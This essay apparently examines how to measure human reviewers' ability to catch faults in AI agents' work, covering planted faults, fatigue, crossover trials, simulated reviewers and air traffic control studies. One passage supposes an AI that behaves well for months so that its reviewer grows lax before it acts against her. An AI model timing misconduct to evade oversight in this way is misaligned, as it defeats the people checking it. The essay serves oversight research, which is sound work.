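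The game used a different measure of rarity, which was how often each of 78 items appeared. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that players found 92% of the items with a frequency above 1% but only 27% of those below 0.15%. Half of the bags contained something illegal, so players couldn't have fallen into the habit of clearing every bag. They seem to have looked for the items they usually found.

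This is a problem for seeded testing, because a company that plants many ordinary logic errors might keep its developers alert to those while they go on missing hidden back doors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found something similar when people searched for rare letters. Planting known targets, with feedback, reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target was the same letter. The company should therefore vary the kinds of fault it plants and report results for the rare kinds separately.

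Some misses have simpler causes. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) suggests that many come from answering too fast, and that people can fix them if they can change their answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues instead blame drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people in which the rare targets appeared 10% of the time. A button for undoing an approval would cost the company little, but it wouldn't help a developer who hadn't been thinking about the change.

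Testing one person at the true fault rate isn't practical. If one change in a thousand is faulty, a developer who reviews 100 changes a week would need almost eight years to encounter 40 faults. The company could instead plant faults in 10% of changes for some developers, 3% for others and 1% for the rest, and measure how steeply the detection rate falls as faults become rarer. It would still have to extrapolate from 1% to 0.1%, but it would have evidence from its own reviewers and code.

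### Practice, habit and trust

Fatigue and rarity make a short test overestimate performance on a long shift, but practice has the opposite effect. At a symposium in 1961, one researcher reported that people who repeated a vigilance task the next day found more signals and raised fewer false alarms, the pattern expected from improved sensitivity. Developers also learn which mistakes an agent tends to make. One who knows that the agent mishandles time zones will check for that first, which helps until an update changes what it gets wrong.

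Reviewers also come to trust an AI that keeps succeeding. After 500 sound changes in a row, a developer can reasonably conclude that fewer than about 0.6% are faulty, and she will probably check less carefully than she did on her first day. An AI working against her could behave well for months while it waited for her to check less carefully. A one-week trial would test her only while she was still suspicious.

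Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used Claude Code, has the best data on experience. New users let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

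That could be right, but interruptions are a weak measure of checking. Only 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. Also, only people who liked the tool enough to stay reach 750 sessions.

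Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections, which could explain the drop. Nobody counted the errors the staff let through, so we can't tell whether they also became less careful.

Approval rates have the same weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The later figure was 97%. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which is more informative because it shows that they do push back on some things, although a plan is also more open to disagreement than a routine command.

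Experience with a tool is different from knowledge of the task. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction in expert sessions and five in novice ones. If long-standing users of Claude Code also tend to know their subject better, some of the freedom they give it comes from expertise rather than growing trust. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to follow the same developers over time and keep planting faults.

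### How a crossover trial can hide a real difference

In a crossover trial, every reviewer works under both protocols, one after the other. Suppose protocol B raises the share of faults caught by 5 percentage points over protocol A, and practice adds another 20 points in the second period. If everyone starts with A and catches 60% of faults, they then catch 85% with B, so B appears to be 25 points better.

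The usual solution is counterbalancing, in which half the reviewers start with each protocol.

| Group | First period | Second period | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60% with A | 85% with B | +25 |
| B, then A | 65% with B | 80% with A | −15 |

The average of +25 and −15 is +5, the true difference. Practice helped B in one group and A in the other by the same amount, so its effect cancels out.

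Now suppose B includes an AI aid that teaches people where to look, and that what they learn adds 10 points to their later scores under A. The second group now scores 65% with B and 90% with A, a difference of −25. The average of +25 and −25 is zero. The company would wrongly conclude that the aid is useless because its benefit lasted after people stopped using it, and testing more developers would only make the company more confident in that conclusion.

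In general, with equal numbers in each order:

estimated difference = true difference − ½ × (boost from B to later work under A − boost from A to later work under B)

If each protocol helps later work under the other by the same amount, the carry-over also cancels out. Counterbalancing therefore corrects for practice effects that don't depend on the protocol, but not for lessons reviewers learn under only one protocol.

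Before trusting the result, the company could check for carry-over by comparing the two groups' averages over both periods. In the example, both groups would average 72.5% without carry-over, but with it the second group averages 77.5%. This check compares different people, so their differences in ability no longer cancel. If ability varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the company would need about 280 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap, even if luck did not affect their scores. Finding no significant carry-over in a trial of ten people is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

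### Washout periods and separate groups

A washout period is a gap between conditions that gives the effect of the earlier one time to fade. If the 10-point boost halves every week, a two-week gap reduces it to 2.5 points and the estimate recovers to 3.75. A night's sleep may cure ordinary tiredness. But a two-week gap doesn't make people forget a useful checking method, and the agent may be updated in the meantime.

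With separate groups, nothing can carry over from one protocol to the other, but the sample has to be larger. The crossover with ten developers and two halves of 40 faults had a standard error of 5.3 points. To match that with separate groups who all review the same 40 faults, the company would need about 44 developers. Forty developers wouldn't quite be enough, because adding people doesn't reduce the part of the error that comes from having only 40 faults.

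A company comparing two screen layouts could reasonably use a crossover, because people are unlikely to learn much from either layout. It should use separate groups to test an AI aid, a training course or anything else meant to change how people think. If it has already run a crossover and suspects carry-over, it can analyse only the first period, which gives the right answer in the example (65% against 60%) but discards half the data.

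### Measuring time instead of removing it

Even a perfect one-hour comparison may lead to the wrong choice of protocol for a full day. Suppose detection starts at 70% under protocol A and falls by 2 percentage points an hour, while under protocol B it starts at 75% and falls by 4 points an hour. In a one-hour test, B averages 73% and A 69%. After two and a half hours, A's detection rate overtakes B's, and over an eight-hour shift A averages 62% and B 59%. Balancing the order of one-hour sessions would not reveal this, because the one-hour result is correct for the first hour.

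The evaluator therefore has to estimate the effects of time by fitting a model in which detection depends on the protocol, the hours worked since a break and the number of earlier sessions. The model has to let the protocol's advantage change with both hours and sessions. The company could also replace the assumed curve in a fatigue formula with the fitted one.

To make such a model possible, the company should place seeded faults at random times through the day, so that difficult ones don't cluster in the afternoon. It should also have developers start in different weeks. If everyone began on the same Monday and the agent had an update in week six, nobody could separate the effect of six weeks' experience from that of the update. With staggered starts, some people would get the new version in their second week and others in their tenth.

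Measuring whether detection declines over a working day takes months of data. If 20 developers each see three seeded faults a week, they will produce 720 results in 12 weeks, with about 180 from the first two hours of an eight-hour day and 180 from the last two. The difference between the detection rates in those two periods would have a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, so the company could expect to notice a 10-point decline but not a 5-point one.

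### Records for a shift or a month

A company that wants to state a detection rate for a whole shift needs seeded cases from the last hours as well as the first, reviewed at the normal pace and with the normal breaks. To state a rate for a month's work, it needs new faults in the final week, given to everyone who started, including those who have lost interest. It also needs the records below.

| Record | Mistake it helps to prevent |
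|---|---|
| Time since the shift began and since the last break, for each item | Treating an afternoon decline as bad luck |
| Decisions on sound items as well as faulty ones | Confusing tiredness with caution |
| Whether the reviewer opened each item, and for how long | Taking lapses for errors of judgement |
| The share of items that are faulty, and how common each kind of fault is | Applying a rate from a half-faulty test to work where faults are rare |
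| What feedback reviewers got, and when | Reporting the effect of the test's feedback as normal performance |
| Each reviewer's earlier sessions and protocols | Missing practice and carry-over |
| The AI's version and the date of each update | Crediting reviewers with an improvement in the AI, or blaming them for subtler faults |
| Reviewers who dropped out | Describing only the people who stayed |

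The company also has to count the changes that nobody reviews. If developers catch 70% of the faults in the changes they review, but by the end of the month let 40% of the agent's changes through unreviewed, they catch only 42% of all the faults. This assumes that unreviewed changes are faulty as often as reviewed ones.

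## Whether simulated reviewers behave like people

The software company would need 12 weeks of seeded testing to find out whether its developers get worse over a working day, and even then it could overlook a 5-point decline. A simulated reviewer could review the same 720 faults in an afternoon. That would help only if it missed about as many faults as the developers do, and mostly the same ones. Almost nobody has tested this directly, but researchers have compared simulated and real participants on many other tasks.

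### Effects that people show, and effects that they don't

An early paper, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), describes giving language models experiments designed for people, including one similar to Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. In a much larger comparison, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) tested language models on 156 published experiments in psychology and management. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, where an effect counts as reproduced if the simulated result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

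However, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Suppose the company simulates 40 changes to its review procedure, of which 10 would help. At these rates, it would get significant results for about 8 of the 10 useful changes and about 25 of the 30 useless ones. Only 8 of the 33 changes with significant results, or 24%, would help, which is no better than picking changes at random.

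This is a worst case, because both figures are the highest reached by any model, and they may come from different models. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect. But a company can't rely on the 81% without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model it plans to use.

The models did less well on more complicated findings. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) notes that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. An AI aid helping novices more than experts would be an interaction. On sensitive topics such as race and gender, replication of main effects fell from 77% to 42%, which is a concern for simulating people who check an AI's treatment of job applicants.

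### What "85% as accurate" means

Researchers can also use simulations to predict what a particular person will do. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person. Hullman and colleagues report that in the study's first version, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

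This measure is fairer than raw accuracy because people change their answers, and a simulation should not be penalized for failing to predict those changes. In a 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated 79.5% of their answers to a long-running national survey. The interview-based simulations matched 69.4% of the original answers, or 87% of the rate at which people matched themselves. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised the match to 72.8%, or 92% of that rate.

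These percentages sound better than they are, because Park and colleagues could have matched 59.3% of the answers by always choosing the most common one. That would count as 75% as accurate as the people, without using any information about individuals. The simulations based on interviews closed half the gap between this baseline and the people's own consistency, since (69.4 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) = 0.5. Simulations that used only demographic facts, such as age and party, matched 60.4%, only slightly more than the baseline.

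For review work, this measure has a worse flaw, which is that a simulation can score highly by always choosing the reviewer's most likely decision. Suppose the first developer has an 80% chance of catching each fault on any given day. If she reviewed the same faults twice without remembering them, her decisions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. A simulation that always predicted a catch would match 80% of her decisions, so its score would be 80/68, or 118%. But it would also put her detection rate at 100% and give the company no misses to study, when the company needs a simulation that misses faults as often as she does.

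### Rebuilding classic experiments

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanStudy-Bench, an open platform that shows which findings a simulation gets wrong. It uses 12 classic studies chosen from about 100 candidates. A language model extracts each study's instructions, conditions and statistical tests from the published article, and people check the extraction. The platform then gives the tasks to a total of 6,588 simulated participants and runs the same tests on their answers. It scores the simulation on 45 hypotheses that later human studies have supported.

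The first of its two scores measures whether people and simulated participants lead to the same conclusion. For each test, the platform turns the human data into a probability that the effect exists, π_h, and does the same with the simulated data to get π_a. In its simplest form, the score is:

agreement = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

The platform's technical report, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), gives an example in which the human data make an effect almost certain (π_h ≈ 1) and a weak simulated result gives π_a = 0.13. The report's formula then gives an agreement of 0.13, but the report prints 0.20. The full version also gives a low score when the simulated effect is in the opposite direction to the human one.

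The second score compares the sizes of the effects, and 1 means an exact match. A simulation that got the direction of every effect right but made them all ten times too large would do badly on it.

Liu and colleagues tried ten models with four kinds of instruction, from none to a detailed life story. The best combination led to the same conclusion as the human data on about 59% of tests (an agreement score of 0.589). The best score for effect size was 0.292, while the technical report estimates that an ideal repeat with people would score about 0.93. Where people showed an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

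One of the failures matters for how review instructions are worded. People tend to choose a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses, but simulated participants often chose the sure option both times. If the company used them to compare "approve changes that are safe" with "reject changes that could do harm", it might miss a real difference in how people respond to the two wordings.

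Success on one finding also did not reliably predict success on another. A quarter of the agreement scores were above 0.9, and 31% were below 0.1. Giving the participants life stories raised agreement by more than 0.02 on 15 hypotheses and lowered it by more than 0.02 on 11.

These results look much worse than the 81% from Cui, Li and Zhou, partly because that study used written scenarios, which suit a language model, whereas HumanStudy-Bench includes laboratory tasks that the team had to turn into text. Its ten models also included small, cheap ones such as GPT-5 Nano and none of the strongest models of late 2026. On the other hand, the platform scores only effects that people are known to show, so it doesn't penalize a simulation for producing effects that don't exist.

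### Simulated customers and real ones

Customer service provides better evidence on how people deal with an AI that makes mistakes. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent handles flight bookings and returned goods while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers.

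The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulation scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that simulated customers push back less when the agent gets something wrong. That would be a serious fault in a simulated reviewer, but the evidence for it is weaker because the researchers counted accusatory words and changes of approach over whole conversations, not just after the agent's errors.

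Even the choice of model to play the customer can change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%, and had people in four countries play the customer. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, close to the simulated average of 50%.

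Despite that closeness, there were large errors in both directions. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulated customer had failed every time, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of the first gap would appear even with a perfect simulation, because a task can fail five times in a row by chance. The second gap is harder to explain by chance, though there were only three tasks at each level.

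The errors were also larger for some groups of people than for others. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulation that a company checked against senior developers in one office could likewise be less accurate for contractors in another country.

### What a simulated reviewer has to reproduce

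Customers differ from reviewers, and the few direct comparisons of real and simulated reviewers on oversight tasks concern debate between AIs. Debate didn't reliably help the weaker AI models that Carro and colleagues tested, but it raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A company that tried debate on AI judges first might therefore have dropped a method that helped people. The personas that Rahman and colleagues used as judges were about 8 points more accurate than people. Both studies compared average accuracy, but an evaluation of oversight also depends on several other properties.

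Simulated reviewers may vary less than real ones. In Park and colleagues' study, answers from demographic simulations had a standard deviation only 70% as large as people's. For simulations based on interviews and survey answers, the figure was 87%. If the 70% ratio held for developers whose true detection rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the simulated standard deviation would be 10.5 points. The company would then estimate its 10th-percentile reviewer's detection rate at about 57%, when the true rate is 51%. The error would be larger if the simulated reviewers were also too accurate on average, a problem that Hazra and colleagues trace back to the early replications. No published study seems to have compared the spread of simulated reviewers' detection rates, or its low end, with that of real reviewers.

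**Shared blind spots.** To predict what two developers would both miss, a simulation has to get the overlap between their mistakes right. Simulated people may be too alike. Park and colleagues found that a simulation based on demographics gave the same answer as a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time, but matched the person it represented only 61% of the time. When the simulation also had interviews and survey answers, it matched the person more often than it matched the generic simulation (73% against 64%). If two simulated developers each miss 30% of faults but are the same model under different names, they could both miss nearly 30%, while the real pair in the earlier example both missed 13%. Here too, nobody appears to have compared simulated pairs with pairs of real reviewers.

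Hoq and Weninger partly tested whether simulated reviewers defer to a confident AI as much as people do. They used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which came with an AI's verdict, and had three models give ratings as each of these people. The presence of a verdict accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in those of Llama 3.2, a much smaller model. GPT-5.2 also came closest to predicting how far each verdict would move people's ratings of a headline. But the study measured how far people moved towards the AI's verdict, not how often they accepted a confident mistake after a chance to check it.

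A model that isn't told to imitate anyone may check an AI's work quite differently from a person. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave models 324 scenarios with an unreliable partner and compared their choices with the mathematically best ones. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where not testing was best. Neither model seems to behave much like Anthropic's paid testers, who let 86% of dangerous commands through.

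**Change over hours.** No study seems to have tested whether a simulated reviewer gets worse over a shift the way people do. Zhang and colleagues' fatigue formula assumes the decline, so it can't be evidence for it. In the nearest test, which was of workload, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026, *Synthetic TLX*) had 162 people write emails, shop online or solve a mystery with a chatbot, then rate how demanding it was on six scales. The researchers also had a model do the same tasks and predict the ratings.

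At best, the model's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.83, probably partly because of easy contrasts, such as writing an email being more mental than physical work. When the researchers made the tasks harder, the model's ratings usually changed more than people's did. The model also got the order of difficulty wrong in two of the three tasks. For example, people found a confusing shop layout more demanding than extra steps at the checkout, but the model predicted the reverse. The whole study took people 34 minutes or less on average, so it doesn't show what happens several hours into a shift.

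Reviewers also learn from one session to the next. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a small study of repeated use, compared GPT-4o with 30 people while a writing assistant adapted to their preferences. GPT-4o showed signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately.

### Better models and more personal data

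Defenders of simulation can reply that many of these failures come from weak models and descriptions of people that lack detail. GPT-5.2 did far better than Llama 3.2 on the headlines. In Park and colleagues' study, basing simulations on interviews and survey answers roughly halved seven of the eight distortions measured. A model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better still, matching 75.2% of answers. In the one experiment where people showed no significant effect, simulations based on demographics showed one, but those based on interviews did not.

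With the richest descriptions, the simulated effects in five published experiments were typically 4.9 times as large as people's, down from 8.2 times with demographics alone. Suppose a new AI aid's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, but a simulation estimates 0.98. If the company relied on that estimate, it would plan a trial with about 18 people in each group when it needs nearly 400, and would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the benefit. The simulated and human effects had a correlation of 0.92, but with only five experiments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

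Richer descriptions didn't improve the simulations' predictions of what people did in games played for real money. The simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The simulated players were too rational, and using interviews did not change that.

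Reviewing code is more like these games than like a survey, because the company wants to know what developers do rather than what they think. Interviews may not reveal what they do, since people who rated themselves as more thorough in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were no more thorough than the rest. Interviewing 20 developers for two hours each would also take as long as having them review 120 seeded faults at twenty minutes per review.

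Newer models also do not necessarily resemble people more closely. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o, given only demographics, reproduced the spread of people's answers better than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models simulated customers more realistically within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. When they rewrote one simulated customer's instructions to correct the faults they had found, its score on their index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

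### Which errors calibration can repair

According to *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometrics, simulated subjects can replace people only if they reproduce people's behaviour without error. As a remedy, it proposes collecting some human responses and using the simulation to amplify them. Statistical calibration does this, and it works well when the error in an average is stable, as in the earlier example, where the simulated reviewer was 12 points too accurate.

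But subtracting 12 points from every simulated reviewer's score doesn't change the spread. If the standard deviation is 10.5 points for simulated reviewers and 15 for real ones, the corrected average is right, but the estimate for a 10th-percentile reviewer is still about 6 points too high. Similarly, correcting each reviewer's miss rate to 30% doesn't determine how often two of them miss the same fault, which could be anywhere from 0% to 30% of the time.

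Kuo and colleagues rescaled the model's workload ratings to the human scale by fitting a straight line, which reduced the average error a lot. They measured the improvement on the same ratings they used to fit the line, so it would probably be smaller on new tasks. Rescaling also can't correct a model that ranks the wrong shop design as more demanding, because a rising line keeps the scores in the same order.

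In principle, the company can use calibration to correct estimates of almost any quantity it can also measure in people, not only averages, but each quantity needs its own human data.

| What the company wants to estimate | Human data it needs for the correction |
|---|---|
| Average detection rate | Developers' judgements on a random sample of the faults |
| Benefit of an AI aid | Judgements made with the aid and without it |
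| Spread between reviewers, and its low end | Many faults for each of many developers |
| Faults that two reviewers both miss | Judgements by both developers on the same faults |
| Deference to a confident AI | Cases where the AI is confidently wrong, as well as cases where it is right |
| Change over a shift | Judgements from the last hours as well as the first |

A few hundred human judgements may be enough to estimate the average, but estimating the low end takes far more. Testing 40 developers on 75 faults each would give the company 3,000 judgements and cost $52,500 at the rate Recchia and colleagues paid. The company could then calculate the low end directly from the developers' scores, and would have little need for the simulation.

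## What air traffic control trials teach

The software company could in principle test all its developers on 75 faults each. Air traffic researchers rarely have that option, because controllers take three years to train (Silicon UK, *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*) and the experienced ones are needed at work. Many trials have only 8 or 16 participants, so researchers have had to find ways to learn more from each one. Some of their methods would suit reviewers of AI, though some of their conclusions are weaker than they look.

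### The controller's task

A controller watches aircraft in one block of airspace on a radar screen. At cruising height, two aircraft are too close if they are within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers call it a conflict when they expect two aircraft to get this close, and they resolve it by telling one or both pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Newer software can predict conflicts and suggest solutions, which makes the controller a reviewer who accepts or rejects each suggestion.

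Testing an unproven tool on real flights could endanger passengers, so researchers begin with human-in-the-loop simulations, in which real controllers handle simulated traffic. The simulator records every instruction and can give each controller the same aircraft in the same positions, which never happens with real traffic.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The MUFASA project, part of a European programme to modernize air traffic control, tested whether controllers would accept advice from software that solved conflicts between aircraft exactly as they did. No such software existed, so the researchers simulated it by replaying the controllers' own decisions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the fullest account.

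Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part. In the first week, each did 16 practice runs and then worked without advice through 16 two-minute scenarios, which ran at four times normal speed. The researchers had made these from just four scenarios by rotating each to four different angles and renaming the points where aircraft left the airspace, so the controllers solved each conflict four times without knowing it.

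In the fourth week, the same people saw the scenarios again, this time with advice on the screen and 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently. The researchers presented all of it as coming from a computer, and said that it would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution. Afterwards, the controllers reported that they hadn't recognized their own solutions.

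| Source of the advice | Accepted | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own earlier solution | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's different solution | 145 of 256 (56.6%) | 5.9 seconds |

People were more willing to accept their own solutions (p = 0.005), but still rejected 64, or 25%. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61, or 23.8%. Westin's figure of 64 fits the other totals in the thesis, and the difference hardly matters.

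Controllers may have rejected the advice because they were prejudiced against computers or because they disliked advice from any source. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it had no condition in which the same advice appeared to come from a person. The controllers may also have changed their minds since the first week, or failed to see from the display why the solution was a good one. The instructions encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred, and they faced no penalty for rejecting advice.

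Traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution was offered. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate it. That would be a serious problem for a safeguard, but the trial can't show whether it did any harm, because every piece of advice was safe. The 175 rejections were therefore closer to false alarms than to caught errors, and the trial didn't measure how often controllers would have caught dangerous advice.

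### What counts as the same solution

One explanation for the rejections is that controllers don't solve the same conflict the same way every time. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. After 14 practice runs, each controller worked ten scenarios. Four contained the same conflict, between two aircraft whose paths crossed at a right angle, and the other six were decoys.

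How consistent a controller appeared depended on how the researchers coded the solutions. For example, a controller might turn aircraft A to pass behind aircraft B one time, and turn B to pass in front of A the next. These solutions differ if coded by which aircraft she turned, but match if coded by which aircraft passes first.

| What counts as the same solution | Controllers who gave it at least 3 times in 4, of 14 |
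|---|---|
| Moving only A, or only B | 6 |
| Turning one aircraft right, or left | 8 |
| The same aircraft passing in front | 8 |
| Sending the first aircraft moved behind the other, or in front | 11 |

When the first two codings were combined to account for both the aircraft and the direction of its turn, only three controllers were consistent. Yet every controller was consistent by at least one of the researchers' definitions. The controllers' stated preferences didn't settle the matter either. Seven consistently sent A behind B, but none of the 14 chose that solution when asked later how they would prefer to solve the conflict.

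Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers are consistent but have different individual styles. But their consistency test was easy to pass, because it required only three matching solutions out of four. Someone who tossed a coin each time to choose between "behind" and "in front" would pass 62.5% of the time, so about 9 of the 14 controllers would have passed by luck, compared with the 11 who did. With several definitions of a matching solution, most people would pass under at least one. Ten controllers gave the same solution all four times by at least one definition, which is stronger evidence, but having several definitions made this easier too.

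Westin's thesis applies similar codings to the solutions that the 16 Irish controllers gave without advice, which allows a fairer comparison with chance. The "expected" columns below show how many controllers would have passed if each had drawn every solution at random from the whole group's solutions.

| Conflict | Same aircraft in front at least 3 times in 4 | Expected | First aircraft moved went the same way (behind or in front) at least 3 times in 4 | Expected |
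|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 14 |

These results show no sign of personal style. Controllers repeated themselves on the first and fourth conflicts mainly because nearly everyone put the same aircraft in front. A finer coding slightly suggests habit. On the fourth conflict, four controllers chose the same right turn at least three times, when about two would be expected by chance. But these numbers don't fully support the thesis's conclusion that controllers "were consistent but did not agree". On the first conflict, 64 attempts produced 20 different solutions. With that much variation, controllers could easily reject a quarter of their own solutions without any prejudice against computers.

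Code reviewers usually give one of two verdicts, which makes their responses easier to classify, but the same problem can arise. Suppose a developer rejects a faulty change twice, first because she found the bug and then because she disliked the name of a variable. Her verdict was consistent, but she would have approved the change the second time if she had liked the name. The company should decide before the trial whether a rejection for the wrong reason counts as catching the bug.

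### What five and nine people couldn't settle

The Swedish follow-up also tried to test the other two explanations. Five experienced controllers received some advice labelled as coming from an air traffic controller and some labelled as coming from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice. A technical fault lost some of one controller's data, so most of the analysis uses data from only four people.

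This result is almost useless for deciding whether controllers are biased against automation. Suppose they would reject 20% of advice from a computer and none from a colleague. With ten pieces of advice under each label, there would still be a 38% chance of at most one rejection. In questionnaires, the controllers rated the human's advice as slightly safer and closer to what they would have done, although the solutions were equivalent. Two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, so high acceptance doesn't mean that a reviewer has been persuaded.

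The nine trainees tested two displays. One showed which directions were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the safe combinations of direction and speed. Trainees found the fuller display more cluttered but said it helped them understand the advice. They accepted the same amount of advice with both displays. But with only 18 pieces of advice per display, the trial couldn't rule out a true difference in acceptance rates of almost 30 percentage points in favor of either display.

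The trainees also accepted 14 of 18 solutions like their own and 12 of 18 unlike their own. Westin and colleagues describe this as replicating the original result. The difference is in the same direction, but it amounts to two solutions.

### Eight experts or two hundred students

Other research teams have chosen differently between having expert participants and having many participants. Willems and Heiney (2002) favored expertise in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, testing 16 certified controllers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The controllers used real operational equipment in invented airspace, so none had the advantage of knowing it already. They handled light and heavy traffic with three sets of tools: paper flight records, electronic records with conflict warnings, and software that predicted conflicts and let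 them try out a plan.

Expert observers generally rated performance as equal or better with more automation, but the controllers' workload rose and they became less aware of the traffic. This was partly because of how they worked in pairs. One controller talks to pilots while a second assists, and the new software drew the assistant's eyes away from the radar screen. In heavy traffic, the assistant had to choose between using the software and helping the partner. A trial of one person working alone would not have shown this. Trust in the software was also lowest in heavy traffic, although the software hadn't changed.

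The controllers had never used the planning tool before the study. Willems and Heiney suggest that this may be why the controllers found work with full automation more difficult. The study's results are therefore a better guide to the first weeks with a new tool than to the second year.

NASA researchers ran two studies that divided the work between controllers and software in different ways. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, eight retired controllers sometimes found and solved conflicts themselves, and sometimes used a screen that hid all the aircraft until the software detected a conflict. They issued a solution within 30 seconds for 59% of the conflicts they found themselves and 49% of those the software found.

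People may solve a problem faster if they have been following events, which would matter for any safeguard that calls in a human only when something goes wrong. The 10-point gap may be real, but this design can't show how much of it comes from following events, because the researchers measured the two times differently. The clock started automatically when the software found the conflict, but when controllers found it, the clock started only once they pressed a key. A controller who pressed it late would seem to have solved the conflict faster. Aircraft labels also overlapped when the hidden traffic reappeared, so controllers may have had to tidy the screen first. Mercer and colleagues mention both problems.

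The other NASA study, *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller* (Edwards, Homola and colleagues), used eight former controllers and a more realistic simulator to repeat earlier research on students. The controllers took longest to report conflicts, about 340 seconds on average, when detecting them was their only job and software did everything else. When they also did routine tasks, such as handing aircraft over to the next controller, the average fell to about 282 seconds. So giving a reviewer less to do doesn't always make her quicker. But controllers with time to spare sometimes wait to see whether a conflict is real, so the slower reports may have been deliberate.

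The study mainly tested whether high workload and poor awareness of the traffic do more harm together than separately, as the student study had suggested. None of the relevant differences was statistically significant, but Edwards and colleagues call the patterns robust because similar ones had appeared among the students. The eight participants were divided into as many as four groups, with about two people in each, and the patterns changed from one division of work to another. The study therefore neither confirms the student result nor gives much reason to doubt it.

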